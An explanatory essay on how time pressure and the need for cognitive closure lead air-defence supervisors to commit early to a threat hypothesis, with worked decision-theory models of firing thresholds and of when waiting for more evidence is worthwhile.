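# Need for closure and premature commitment to a threat hypothesis under time pressure

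## Judging a threat before the time runs out

Threat assessment means deciding whether a detected person, or whoever controls a detected object, intends to attack. Air-defence crews, sentries and police officers do this, often within a time limit set by the possible attacker. In air defence, the clearest case, radar shows the crew an approaching aircraft long before anyone can see it. The aircraft's speed determines how long they have to decide, and an error in either direction can kill people.

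The suspicion is that people who have to decide this quickly may come to want any definite answer, take the first one they get, and then pay little attention to whatever contradicts it. This risk matters more now that the first answer often comes from a computer, as a symbol or a one-word label on a screen, and a person has to decide what to do about it.

### One aircraft, five minutes

In a hypothetical case, a warship is patrolling a narrow sea when its radar picks up an aircraft 60 nautical miles away, at 14,000 feet, flying towards the ship at 420 knots, or seven nautical miles a minute. If the aircraft could be carrying a missile with a range of 25 nautical miles, the crew has five minutes before waiting becomes dangerous.

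Radar returns a series of separate detections. Dennehy, Nesbitt and Sumey's 1994 paper on US Navy displays, *Real-Time Three-Dimensional Graphics Display for Antiair Warfare Command and Control*, explains how a ship's systems correlate recurring detections into a track, which is a detected object with a position, altitude, speed and heading that the system follows over time. A naval force may have more than 100 aircraft on its screens at once. On the displays of that period, an officer had to select a track to read its altitude and keep watching the number to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or diving.

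The next step is to identify the track. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), a US military doctrine manual, describes two ways to do this. Positive identification relies on physical evidence: somebody sees the aircraft, a sensor recognises its emissions, or it answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers if the equipment works. Procedural identification relies on conduct. An aircraft that keeps to the agreed routes and heights counts as friendly, while one that breaks the rules, and that nobody has positively identified, may count as hostile. The aircraft in the example sends no IFF reply. An enemy aircraft would not reply, but a civilian aircraft or a friendly one with a broken transponder might not either.

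Either an operator or a machine can assign the label. Aegis, the combat system on many US warships, and Patriot, the US Army's ground-based missile system, have an automatic identification function. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say such functions save work and time when the sky is crowded, but warn that they can also lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians and accidental protection for the enemy. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) distinguishes three levels of identification: whose side the aircraft is on, what type it is, and what it intends. If the ship's system marks the track "hostile" after one minute, that symbol may show only whose side the aircraft is on, while the decision to fire depends largely on its intent.

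In *Air Threat Assessment*, Liebhaber and Feher list 18 cues that US Navy air-defence personnel use to judge whether an aircraft is a threat, though a typical participant in their studies consulted between six and 13. Six carried the most weight: where the aircraft came from, its IFF (identification friend or foe) response, intelligence reports, altitude, distance from a commercial air route, and the type of radar it was using. Speed also counted. In the model they built from these studies, a speed of 250 knots near a coast adds 0.2 points to a threat rating from one to seven, and 500 knots adds 1.8.

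Few of these cues show on their own whether an aircraft is a threat. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, note that crews generally treat an aircraft above 20,000 feet as no threat and one below 10,000 feet as more of a threat. Many aircraft fly between those altitudes, and the one in the example is in the middle of that range. A pilot who does not answer the crew's radio warning may be attacking the ship, merely harassing it, or flying without a radio that can receive the call.

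The decision falls to the supervisor, who oversees the weapon and can approve, stop or order its use. Besides firing or waiting, the supervisor can change course, repeat the warning, point a fire-control radar at the aircraft or send a fighter to look. The Joint Chiefs of Staff separate the authority to identify a track from the authority to engage it, so a "hostile" label is not formally an order to fire. Experiments are needed to test whether supervisors also treat identification and engagement as separate decisions.

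### Two ways to be wrong

The supervisor can fire on a harmless aircraft or hold fire against an attacker. The US Navy set up a research programme called TADMUS (Tactical Decision Making Under Stress) after the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner and the USS Stark held its fire against an aircraft that then attacked it. Such mistakes still happen. On 4 December 2026, a US aircraft brought down a US Air Force F-16 in the Middle East. Phillips (2026), in *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*, reported that the pilot ejected and that the military put the loss down to "incorrect targeting".

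A crew that fires on fewer harmless aircraft will usually spare more attackers, and vice versa. For example, a crew might combine all the cues into a single threat score that averages 0 for harmless aircraft and 2 for attackers, with both groups normally distributed and a standard deviation of 1. If the crew fires whenever the score passes 1, it will fire on 16 per cent of harmless aircraft and spare 16 per cent of attackers. If it lowers the threshold to 0, it will spare only about 2 per cent of attackers but fire on half of the harmless aircraft. If it raises the threshold to 2, it will fire on only about 2 per cent of harmless aircraft but spare half of the attackers.

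Better evidence reduces both kinds of error because it separates the two groups more clearly. If attackers averaged 3, a line at 1.5 would cut both error rates to about 7 per cent. Taking longer to decide can provide some of that separation. Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, a review of laboratory research on people who supervise automatic systems, cites several studies in which observers' ability to tell a signal from noise rose almost linearly with response time. But the aircraft gets closer while the crew waits. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that, under many simultaneous attacks, a commander may have to accept weaker identification and more friendly fire to stop any "leaker" from getting through.

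Moray found that a deadline affected two operators in opposite ways. Just before it, one became much more reluctant to report a signal and the other much more willing, as if one had resolved never to say "yes" when in doubt and the other never to say "no". Results from two people in a laboratory are weak evidence about warships, but they show that wanting an answer is different from wanting that answer to be "hostile".

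In a baseline test for TADMUS, experienced naval officers erred mostly by failing to act. Hutchins and colleagues put six pairs of officers through four 25-minute scenarios in a simulated Aegis control room. Each scenario had 11 to 14 aircraft or ships that needed attention. The officers made an average of 14 tactically significant errors, with a range of nine to 22, and carried out only half of the actions that their rules of engagement required. There were two wrongful engagements, which made up 3 per cent of the errors in the category "loss of situation awareness", and the fault in those cases lay more in skipped checks than in the choice of target.

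Premature commitment can mean settling too early on "harmless" as well as rushing to shoot. One error the researchers describe was dismissing an aircraft as no threat because it had passed its closest point to the ship, even though it was still within missile range.

### Terms for a judgment that sticks

Several words for these mistakes overlap in ordinary use, so the table defines them using the aircraft from the example. It also adds later events to the example. In the third minute the aircraft climbs to 16,000 feet, and its only radar emissions match those of a civil weather radar.

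| Term | Meaning | The same aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Threat hypothesis | The working belief that a detected object or person intends to attack | One minute in, the supervisor believes that the aircraft is on an attack run. |
| Premature commitment | Settling on a hypothesis, or acting on it, while further evidence is available at a cost worth paying | The supervisor fires in the second minute, with three minutes of fairly safe watching left. |
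| Primacy effect | Giving the earliest evidence more weight than its content deserves | The missing IFF reply outweighs the climb only because it came first. |
| Recency effect | Giving the latest evidence more weight than its content deserves | A slight turn towards the ship in the fifth minute wipes out everything that pointed to an airliner. |
| Anchoring | The pull of an initial value or label on a later judgment, beyond the evidence that it carries | A displayed threat rating of six leads the supervisor to settle on five, where the same evidence without the number would have led to three. |
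| Confirmation bias | Seeking or reading evidence in ways that favour a belief already held | The supervisor takes the climb for the start of a diving attack and never asks about airline timetables. |

One observation can fit several rows. A supervisor who still says "hostile" in the fifth minute may have given the early cues too much weight, relied on the label, or looked only for supporting evidence. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to change one thing at a time: the order of the cues, the presence of the label, or the supervisor's freedom to choose what to look at.

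In Liebhaber and Feher's study, participants seemed to begin with a template, an idea of the type of aircraft they were facing, which determined the cues they checked. Someone who thought it was an airliner would check different cues from someone who thought it was a fighter. When a cue did not fit, participants accommodated it within the template, and in about 36 per cent of such cases they offered an explanation. The researchers found no evidence that anyone switched templates. Participants did respond to contrary evidence by changing their threat ratings, sometimes because of a single important cue, but they kept their idea of what the aircraft was. The researchers inferred the templates from the order and choice of cues and did not study how templates form, so it is unclear whether they come from the first cue, a first label or experience.

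### Time pressure, danger and workload

People often blame bad decisions on "stress", but they use the word for three separate things. Time pressure is having too little time for the judgment at hand. Stress from danger is the mind and body's response to possible harm. Hutchins and colleagues list fear and anxiety among the strains of a ship's control room, along with fatigue, noise and heat. Workload is how much a person has to handle at once.

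The supervisor in the example has five minutes, might die, and may have a dozen other tracks to watch. In research, time pressure, danger and workload can occur separately. A student with ten seconds to answer a question on a screen feels time pressure without danger, while a bomb-disposal officer with all afternoon faces danger without time pressure. An operator in a quiet simulator with 14 slow-moving tracks has mostly workload, and its effects can look much like stubbornness. To notice a dive on the older naval displays, an officer had to remember that a track had been at 14,000 feet a minute earlier and compare that with its current 10,000, while cycling through three or four other tracks. Moray puts the span of immediate memory at about seven items, and at about three when new items keep replacing old ones. An officer who misses the change may still be willing to revise his judgment.

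The boundaries are blurry, though. Moray takes seriously a colleague's argument that all workload is time stress, since a person who can attend to only one thing at a time is always late for the next. People also set deadlines for themselves. Moray guesses that, given a problem with no solution, some people would admit defeat when their patience ran out and others would invent an answer so they could stop. He adds that novice programmers who cannot find their mistake after a "reasonable time" often decide that the hardware must be at fault.

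The right remedy depends on why the supervisor errs. A machine that tracks altitudes and suggests an identity should help if the supervisor has too much to remember. But if the supervisor is too eager for an answer, the machine could make matters worse by supplying one early.

### The suspected chain

The suspicion combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others. The first is that a deadline raises the need for cognitive closure, the desire for any definite answer over continued uncertainty. The second is that the person then adopts the first answer available, which psychologists call seizing. The third is that the person goes on to discount evidence against that answer, which psychologists call freezing.

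Moray, summarizing reviews of how people handle statistical evidence, reports that they tend to demand too much information and wait too long to decide. If so, a deadline might move their decisions closer to the right time. Extra mistakes under a deadline do not show a need for closure, because a person with half the time sees fewer cues and will make more mistakes even with perfectly balanced judgment. A fair test has to measure the desire for an answer or the search for information, as well as errors.

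Experts seem to routinely take the first answer. Hutchins and colleagues cite an analysis of 14 real incidents on Aegis cruisers, in which officers reached about 87 per cent of their situation assessments by matching what they saw to what they knew, and compared several courses of action in only 5 per cent of their decisions about what to do. Much of the value of experience lies in this kind of recognition. It becomes premature commitment only when another look would have been worth the delay.

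The evidence for discounting contrary evidence is older and broader. Moray summarizes research showing that people give too much weight to early events in a series, consider too few hypotheses and resist changing their minds when later evidence arrives. He also says that with enough practice they come surprisingly close to the best possible performance, and warns that very little of this research directly studied supervisors of automatic systems. To test the claim, researchers would need to give the same contrary cue to people who have committed to a hypothesis and people who have not, then compare how much weight each group gives it with how much it deserves.

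A machine can give the first answer about whether a target is a threat. The National Interest's *Fact*, an article on Patriot in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, describes how the system's computer compared a target's speed, altitude and transponder signal with the profile of an enemy aircraft or missile and displayed the target as hostile if they matched. What the operator does next depends on the mode. In a 2017 account for CNAS, a Washington think tank, the psychologist John Hawley describes a semi-automatic mode that keeps the operator in the loop and an automatic mode that leaves the operator much less to do. According to a Pentagon task force quoted by MIT Technology Review, crews in 2003 ran Patriot largely on automatic and had been trained to trust the software.

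Inside Unmanned Systems' *New JIATF 401 Handbook Reframes Counter-Drone Defense Around Five First Principles* summarises a 2026 US handbook in which artificial intelligence handles sensor data and people choose what to engage. Even under this arrangement, a machine-generated label can lead a supervisor to commit too early to a threat hypothesis if it arrives before any other information.

A supervisor who gives weight to such a label is not necessarily biased, since a label from a reliable system is good evidence. But people can count the same evidence twice when they check the label. In the example, the ship's system marked the aircraft "hostile" because of its speed, heading and missing IFF reply, so those three facts are not further evidence for the label. The climb and the weather radar are the new information, and they arrive two minutes after the label.

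## The theory of need for closure

Anyone trying to settle a question could always look at more evidence. In *The Psychology of Closed-Mindedness* (2004), the social psychologist Arie Kruglanski argues that thinking has no natural end point, but people have to act, so they need some way to shut out further information and feel that they know enough. He regards this ability as useful and largely unavoidable. It does harm when the wish to stop is strong enough to end the search too early.

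In the theory, the need for closure varies along a scale. At one end people badly want an answer, and at the other they want to avoid having one, perhaps to keep their options open. People differ in where they usually stand on the scale, and circumstances can move anyone along it.

### What raises and lowers the need

According to Kruglanski, the need for closure grows with the benefits a person sees in having an answer and the drawbacks they see in lacking one. A deadline raises the need because an answer lets the person act in time. Noise, fatigue, alcohol and boredom should raise it too, because they make thinking unpleasant and an answer lets the person stop. This is a bold claim because it treats noise and deadlines as interchangeable causes of a single motive.

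Fear of a serious mistake should lower the need for closure, as should having to justify the decision or finding the problem interesting for its own sake. Kruglanski thinks people are unaware of these effects, so they may feel they considered about the right amount of information even when they stopped too early or searched for too long.

A supervisor watching an approaching aircraft faces a deadline, and perhaps noise and fatigue, all of which raise the need for closure. The supervisor also has good reason to fear a mistake, which lowers it. The theory has no formula for weighing these effects, so a researcher could attribute quick decisions to the deadline and hesitation to the fear. Either explanation is weak unless someone has measured the need for closure or deliberately changed it.

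Fear of error can even make people accept an answer faster. If the answer comes from a source they consider beyond doubt, which Kruglanski calls an "epistemic authority", wanting to be right gives them a reason to accept it at once. His examples are parents, gurus and the printed page, but a ship's identification system could have the same standing with a crew that has learned to trust it. High stakes might then make a "hostile" label more persuasive to that crew.

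### Seizing and freezing

Kruglanski and Webster (1996), in *Motivated closing of the mind*, derive two tendencies from the need for closure. Urgency, the inclination to reach an answer as soon as possible, leads to seizing. Permanence, the inclination to keep the answer for as long as possible, leads to freezing. Kruglanski and Webster assume that people with a strong need for closure find it unpleasant to have no answer, so they seize on one to end the discomfort and freeze on it to keep the discomfort from returning.

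A belief "crystallizes" when a hesitant guess comes to feel like a fact. The theory's most distinctive prediction is that a strong need for closure makes people easier to persuade before this moment, because any argument offers a way out of uncertainty, and harder to persuade afterwards. Kruglanski reports this pattern in mock jurors. Noise made them more open to a partner's arguments if they had no firm view of the case and more resistant if they had one. He adds that people with a strong need for closure may follow a leader obediently on new matters and be very stubborn on old ones.

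The same reasoning applies to a machine's label. Suppose "hostile" appears after one minute, when the supervisor has seen little more than a dot moving towards the ship. The supervisor has not yet formed a view, so seizes on the label and gives too little weight to the climb and the weather radar two minutes later. If the label instead appears in the fourth minute, when the supervisor has already decided that the aircraft is an airliner off its route, the supervisor explains it away, even if the system has detected something important.

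A strong need for closure could lead supervisors to rely too much or too little on a machine, depending on when they see its label. Having them form their own opinion first would not remove the problem, since they could freeze on their first guess.

The prediction is hard to test because nobody can see a belief crystallize. If researchers infer that a belief has crystallized from a person's refusal to give it up, the prediction can never fail, so they have to identify the moment of crystallization some other way. In the mock-jury study, the experimenters gave only some participants a legal analysis that supported a firm opinion. Vermeir, Van Kenhove and Hendrickx, who studied shoppers in a simulated store, defined crystallization as the point after which a shopper kept using the same rule to choose a brand.

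Urgency and permanence can also conflict, because a quick answer may not last. *When the Need for Closure Promotes Complex Cognition* (Strojny, Kossowska and Strojny, 2016) reviews studies in which people with a strong need for closure searched more than others, mostly when they had no earlier opinion to rely on. In one study, participants had to judge which of two colours was more common in a grid of 25 covered squares. Those with a strong need for closure uncovered more squares when there was no penalty for looking, but the difference disappeared when each look carried a penalty. On a ship, every look uses up some of the time left, so a supervisor who wants a lasting answer might study a distant track with extra care but lose that extra care as the track gets closer.

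### Any answer, or a particular one

The need described so far is for what Kruglanski calls nonspecific closure, where any firm answer will do. People with a need for specific closure want one particular answer. He compares a college admissions officer, who just wants to know an applicant's test score, with the applicant's mother, who wants it to be high. People with a specific need tend to stop looking when the early evidence supports the answer they want, and to keep looking when it does not.

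Most supervisors don't want to hear "hostile", since it means that a missile may be coming and that they may have to kill someone. This should make little difference to a supervisor who only wants the uncertainty to end, because "hostile" and "harmless" both end it. A supervisor who wants the aircraft to be harmless is likely to question a "hostile" label closely and accept a "harmless" one with relief.

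Some supervisors may have the opposite bias. Kruglanski allows for a need to avoid one particular conclusion without a strong desire for its opposite. An officer who has studied the attack on the Stark may not want a fight, but may dread being the person who dismissed a real attacker. That officer would then check the label "harmless" more carefully.

An experiment could separate these motives by giving some supervisors a "hostile" label and others a "harmless" one, with the same evidence and deadline. If the deadline made both labels about equally persuasive, that would suggest the supervisors wanted an answer of any kind. If it made only one label more persuasive, they more likely wanted that particular answer. The result could well be mixed, since Kruglanski expects the two kinds of motive to compete and the stronger to win. He also doubts that clear evidence always limits what people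 can believe, and cites bereaved people who deny that a relative has died.

### Why less thinking can bring more confidence

People with a strong need for closure may feel more confident in their judgments even though they have examined less. Kruglanski attributes this to their wish to be finished, which leads them to think of fewer alternative explanations. Confidence in one explanation depends partly on how plausible the alternatives seem.

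The effect can be large. Suppose the evidence so far justifies a 30 per cent chance that the aircraft is an attacker, 40 per cent that it is an airliner and 30 per cent that it is a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Without any extra evidence, a supervisor who never thinks of the airliner, and treats the other two as equally likely, will put the chance of an attack at 50 per cent, and one who thinks only of an attack will be certain of it.

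A colleague who hears that the supervisor is "sure" therefore learns little unless they also know which explanations the supervisor has ruled out. A one-word label could make the problem worse by suggesting that there is only one explanation.

### The questionnaire and its critics

To measure how people differ, Webster and Kruglanski (1994), in *Individual differences in need for cognitive closure*, published the Need for Closure Scale. It covers five aspects of the need, which Roets (2007), in *The need for closure concept disclosed*, illustrates with sample items:

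| Aspect | Sample item |
|---|---|
| Preference for order | "I like to have a place for everything …" |
| Preference for predictability | "I don't like to go into a situation without knowing what I can expect" |
| Discomfort with ambiguity | "I don't like situations that are uncertain" |
| Closed-mindedness | "I do not usually consult many different opinions before forming my own view" |
| Decisiveness | "When faced with a problem I usually see the one best solution very quickly" |

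Webster and Kruglanski checked that their Need for Closure Scale distinguished between groups they expected to differ, and that high scorers behaved like people whose need for closure had been raised in experiments. They treated the five aspects the scale measures as expressions of one underlying motive.

Neuberg, Judice and West disputed this in 1997. They found that the items were not very consistent with one another and that the five aspects were not all positively correlated. They proposed two factors, decisiveness and a general preference for structure that combined the other four aspects. They also suggested that decisiveness might correspond to seizing and the preference for structure to freezing. Kruglanski, Nadir Atash and colleagues (1997), in *Psychological Theory Testing Versus Psychometric Nay-Saying*, dismissed this last suggestion as "purely speculative".

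The critics were largely right about the statistics. Mannetti, Pierro, Kruglanski and colleagues (2002), in *A cross-cultural study of the need for cognitive closure scale*, found that a two-factor model fitted best, and Roets notes a repeated tendency for people who scored high on decisiveness to score lower on the rest of the scale. The critics' interpretation of the factors has less support. Strojny and colleagues report that a 2006 test failed to match the two factors to seizing and freezing.

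The wording of the decisiveness items may explain much of the trouble. Seeing the best solution very quickly is an ability, and a person can have it without minding uncertainty. Mannetti and colleagues pointed this out, and Roets wrote new items about the need to decide. Pierro and Kruglanski had already produced a 14-item version in 2005, which *Psychometric Properties of the Need for Cognitive Closure Scale* (2025) describes as having seven items on urgency and seven on permanence. The problem still affects how to read studies that used the original scale, because an experienced naval officer might score high on decisiveness through skill at the job.

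### Motive or capacity

A rival account holds that pressure takes away people's capacity to think, without changing their motives. A supervisor monitoring a dozen tracks in a noisy control room relies on the first label because they have no mental capacity left to consider anything else. Either account can explain why people under pressure check fewer cues and rely on early ones.

Kruglanski's reasoning makes motivation and capacity hard to separate, since noise is supposed to raise the need for closure by making thinking harder. Roets quotes Kruglanski and Webster as holding that the two multiply, which would mean that a severe shortage of either is enough to cut thinking short.

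Roets, Van Hiel and colleagues (2008), in *Determinants of task performance and invested effort*, tried to separate the effects of motivation and mental capacity. They varied task difficulty, manipulated the need for closure through time pressure, noise and fear of error, and also measured it with a questionnaire. The manipulations reduced both effort and performance, a "dual effect" that did not appear with the questionnaire measure. The researchers took this as a sign that noise and time pressure use up mental capacity as well as changing what people want. That weakens much of the evidence for the theory, because many experiments have used noise or deadlines to raise the need for closure.

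A cleaner method is to change the motive by instruction. In *Two routes to closure*, Kossowska, Bukowski and Czarnek (2014) told some students that intelligent people respond quickly without analysing deeply, and others that intelligent people work carefully. A separate group worked with or without a time limit. The students had to identify the ink colour of words that sometimes named a different colour. Across both methods, a mismatched word slowed students with a raised need for closure by 123 milliseconds and the rest by 166, and accuracy did not fall. If the raised need had simply reduced capacity, the distracting word should have been harder to ignore. But the instruction also encouraged students to hurry, so it was not a pure test of motive. Ignoring a distracting word is also much easier than judging an aircraft. A supervisor who has settled on "hostile" might treat evidence that the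 aircraft is an airliner as the distraction.

Kossowska and colleagues describe a 2013 study in which the two methods had different effects on a harder task, reasoning about social relations. External time pressure made people stop too early and handle late information badly. An instruction that favoured quick reasoning mainly made them rely on information that fitted what they already believed.

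An overloaded supervisor should miss late cues of every kind, including those that support the label, and be unable to recall them afterwards. A display that made the climb obvious should help. A supervisor who is freezing may notice the climb and be able to report it, but discount it because it contradicts the label. A better display would help this supervisor less, and a reminder of the consequences of a mistake might be more effective.

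### The ability to reach closure

The need for closure is also distinct from the ability to reach it. Kossowska and Bar-Tal argue that people vary in this ability, or at least in how much of it they think they have. In a study that Strojny and colleagues describe, participants formed a first impression of a person and then read more about them. A strong need for closure went with better memory for details that fitted the impression, but only among participants who felt able to reach closure. Among those who doubted they could, the relationship reversed. *The need and ability to achieve cognitive structuring* reports four studies in which stress made people high in this ability rely more on ready-made categories.

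Actual mental capacity seems to work differently from this kind of self-belief. Strojny found that, among people with a large working memory, a stronger need for closure was associated with less confirmation bias, perhaps because they could check more evidence without taking much longer. Experience could therefore help or harm a supervisor, depending on whether it mainly adds skill at handling several tracks or confidence in deciding quickly.

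Self-belief can also change with events. *Unraveling Uncertainty* (Kossowska, Szumowska and colleagues, 2024) lists experiences that can make people distrust their usual shortcuts and think more openly, such as failure, a loss of control and information that conflicts with expectations. A supervisor whose system mislabelled an aircraft the day before might want an answer as much as ever, but keep checking because the quick one no longer feels safe.

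## When committing early is the right choice: formal models

Further checking takes time, during which an attacker can strike. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, gives a way to weigh the value of checking against the risk of delay, and so to judge whether a commitment was premature. By this standard, whether a supervisor fired too early depends on the evidence available at the time, not on whether the aircraft turned out to be an attacker or an airliner.

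### The firing threshold

Suppose first that the supervisor must either fire now or hold fire for good. Let p be the probability that the aircraft is hostile, C_F the cost of shooting a harmless aircraft and C_M the cost of sparing an attacker. Firing is a mistake only if the aircraft is harmless, so its expected loss (the average over many such cases) is (1 − p) × C_F. Holding fire is a mistake only if the aircraft is hostile, so its expected loss is p × C_M. Firing loses less when

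p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If sparing an attacker is five times as bad as the other mistake, the threshold falls to about 0.17. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, derive the same rule and show that the threshold falls fastest when the two mistakes are close to equally bad. It drops from 0.50 to 0.33 when sparing an attacker goes from equally bad to twice as bad, but by only about 0.002 when it goes from 20 to 21 times as bad.

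A supervisor who fires at an aircraft that is probably harmless is therefore not necessarily biased. With the five-to-one ratio, the rule favours firing at a 20 per cent chance of hostility. The probability has to reflect how rare attackers are, which matters a great deal when it is based on a machine's label. The rule also assumes that there are only two options, when there is usually a third.

### The price of another look

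The third option is to wait. Suppose p is 0.6 and each kind of mistake has a loss of 1. The expected loss is 0.40 from firing now and 0.60 from holding fire for good. Another minute might reveal a benign cue, such as the signal of a civil weather radar, which appears with probability 0.8 if the aircraft is harmless and 0.1 if it is hostile. The supervisor should hold fire if the cue appears, because the chance of hostility drops to 0.16, and fire if it does not, because the chance rises to 0.87.

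A harmless aircraft may fail to show the cue, which adds 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 to the expected loss, and a hostile one may show it, which adds 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. If nothing could happen during the minute, the expected loss from waiting would be only 0.14.

But a hostile aircraft might strike first, with probability d. A strike is a loss of 1 whatever the cue would have shown, so the expected loss from waiting becomes 0.14 + 0.54d. Waiting has a lower expected loss than firing until d reaches about 0.48. With these numbers, the supervisor should accept almost an even chance that a hostile aircraft strikes first, because the cue is good and the present evidence is poor.

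The answer changes if the loss from sparing an attacker is 5. Firing now still has an expected loss of 0.40, but waiting has an expected loss of 0.38 + 2.7d, so waiting is better only while d is below about 0.007, or one in 135. Danger is only part of the reason. The benign cue would lower the chance of hostility to 0.16, barely under the new firing threshold of 0.17, so holding fire after seeing it would be only slightly better than firing. If the loss were 6, the supervisor should fire even after seeing the cue, and there would be no point in waiting for it.

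The same arithmetic gives the probability of hostility above which firing at once is better than waiting for this cue:

| Chance that a hostile aircraft strikes during the wait | Probability needed, equal costs | Probability needed, sparing an attacker five times worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| 0.78 or more | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The bottom row is the same as the simple threshold. In the rows above it, waiting can be better than firing even when an aircraft passes the simple threshold. If the two errors are equally bad and the chance of a strike is 25 per cent, firing at 0.6 is premature because it is better than never firing but worse than waiting a minute.

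Delay is a drawback only if the supervisor would otherwise fire. If shooting a harmless aircraft were five times worse than sparing an attacker, the threshold for firing would be a 0.83 probability that the aircraft was attacking. A supervisor who put that probability at 0.6 would hold fire anyway, so another look would add no danger. Some trainers teach officers a "quick test" of whether there is time to think further, which applies similar reasoning without the numbers.

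### When evidence keeps arriving

A real track produces a series of cues, and after each one the supervisor must choose whether to act or wait. The standard treatment of this problem grew out of ammunition testing during the Second World War. A US Navy captain complained that firing trials ran to their full planned length even when a seasoned officer could have seen the result after a few hundred rounds. The statistician Abraham Wald took up the problem and devised a test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

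In Wald's sequential test, the observer sets an upper and a lower limit, updates the odds after each observation, and stops when they cross either limit. Suppose the supervisor will decide "hostile" if the probability of hostility reaches 95 per cent and "harmless" if it falls to 5 per cent, and can look for the benign cue repeatedly, with each look independent of the last. The probability starts at 60 per cent. If the first look doesn't find the cue, it rises to 87 per cent, and a second such look raises it to 97 and ends the test. If both looks find the cue, it falls to 2 per cent and the test also ends. If only one does, the probability is 46 per cent and the supervisor looks again.

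Wald's limits stay fixed because, without a deadline, the tradeoff between taking another look and deciding now is always the same at a given level of belief. With a deadline, the tradeoff also depends on how much time has passed. Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, prove that for many kinds of deadline the two limits should move towards each other over time and finally meet.

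Their proof is easiest to follow backwards from the deadline. At the last moment, the observer should give whichever answer is likelier, because being late is worse than guessing. One step earlier, another look is worthwhile only if it could change the answer, so the observer should take it only when their confidence is close to 50 per cent. A step before that, two looks remain, and together they could overturn a somewhat firmer belief. The observer should therefore demand more evidence before answering when the deadline is further off.

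Frazier and Yu also let the observer be unsure when the deadline will fall, as a crew would be if it did not know the range of the missile it may be facing. In their simulations, greater uncertainty reduced the evidence required for a decision and made that reduction begin earlier, since time might run out at any moment. Raising the penalty for lateness also brought decisions forward, but only roughly with the logarithm of the penalty, so even a very large penalty does not justify deciding at first glance in their model.

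So a person may be right to settle for less evidence as time runs out. The decision is premature only if it rests on less evidence than the falling threshold requires at that point.

The model does not fit a warship's situation perfectly. Frazier and Yu penalise both wrong answers equally and assume that the deadline does not depend on which answer is true. *Balancing Suspense and Surprise* (2016) notes this second assumption in earlier work on deadlines. An airliner will not attack, so it sets the crew no deadline. Time that passes without an attack is therefore evidence against hostility. If a hostile aircraft had a 30 per cent chance of striking in the last minute and nothing happened, that alone should lower the probability of hostility from 0.60 to 0.51.

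Firing is also irreversible, whereas a supervisor can treat an aircraft as harmless and keep watching it. An approaching deadline therefore gives no reason to stop monitoring an aircraft that is still within missile range.

### Better safe than sorry

Some evolutionary psychologists think that natural selection has built this kind of threshold into human judgment. Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, set out error management theory, which holds that where one kind of mistake was regularly more harmful than the other in the human past, people evolved a bias towards the less harmful one. They imagine an animal that meets nine sticks for every snake. If overlooking a snake does 50 times as much harm as jumping away from a stick, the animal should jump even when a stick is five times as likely as a snake to produce what it sees, which leaves only about a 2 per cent chance of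 a snake.

In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) applies the same reasoning to panic, cough and fever. If fleeing from a noise uses 100 calories, a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, and flight gives complete protection, an animal should flee whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1 per cent. This is the firing threshold expressed in calories. Fleeing uses 100 calories even when the lion is real, so it saves a net 9,900, and 100 / (100 + 9,900) is 1 per cent. Nesse adds that 99 per cent of such flights will be false alarms, but this is true only for noises right at the threshold, because louder noises will come from lions more often.

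Nesse restricts the principle to responses whose downsides are small compared with the harm they prevent. Shooting down an aircraft does not meet this condition. On a ship, sounding the alarm, readying the crew or turning away comes closer. *The “Clinician’s illusion” and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* recounts another of Nesse's examples, in which an impala hears a noise behind a bush that is too loud for a mouse but not loud enough to be certainly a lion. If it had time, the impala could investigate. Panic prepares it to run before it knows what made the noise.

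There is some evidence of biases in the predicted direction. Haselton and Nettle cite experiments by John Neuhoff in which listeners judged sounds of rising loudness, which usually signal approach, to be closer than equally distant sounds that were fading. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues extend the idea to international relations in their 2013 review, *The evolution of error*. They cite Philip Tetlock's argument that a state does better to overestimate its rivals' hostility than to assume they are benign. That argument is weaker if a false alarm can start a fight.

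McKay and Efferson point out that, in this theory, harmful errors justify a low threshold for acting but don't require inaccurate beliefs. Someone in the path of an approaching object does best to estimate its arrival correctly and get ready early. Believing that it will arrive sooner than it will can help only if something prevents an accurate estimate. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the obstacle might be the demands of working out the odds, since a built-in bias may be faster and use less of the brain's resources.

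Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020) report an experiment in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* in which unequal costs shifted choices towards the less costly error. The researchers also tried to trigger a supposed evolved tendency to see deliberate agents behind events, but this had no detectable effect on participants' choices. The result favours the simpler account, in which people respond to the costs they face, although one failed attempt to trigger the tendency does not disprove it.

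Fox (2024) goes further in *Error management theory and the ability to bias belief and doubt*. He argues that people learn how much evidence to demand about things they cannot directly perceive, such as whether a man is honest, and he calls the claim that they inherit specific biases of this kind a "just-so" story. His own theory also lacks direct evidence of how the ability evolved. A crew cannot directly perceive a pilot's intentions either, so if Fox is right, the amount of evidence it demands will depend more on its training and the incidents it has heard about than on inherited biases.

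### Objections to the arithmetic

An animal that flees too often suffers the consequences itself. On a warship, sparing an attacker kills the crew, but shooting down an airliner kills strangers. If both disasters were equally bad but the supervisor gave the strangers' deaths a tenth of the weight, the threshold for firing would drop from 0.5 to 0.09. The formula doesn't prevent this because it works with any weights the user enters.

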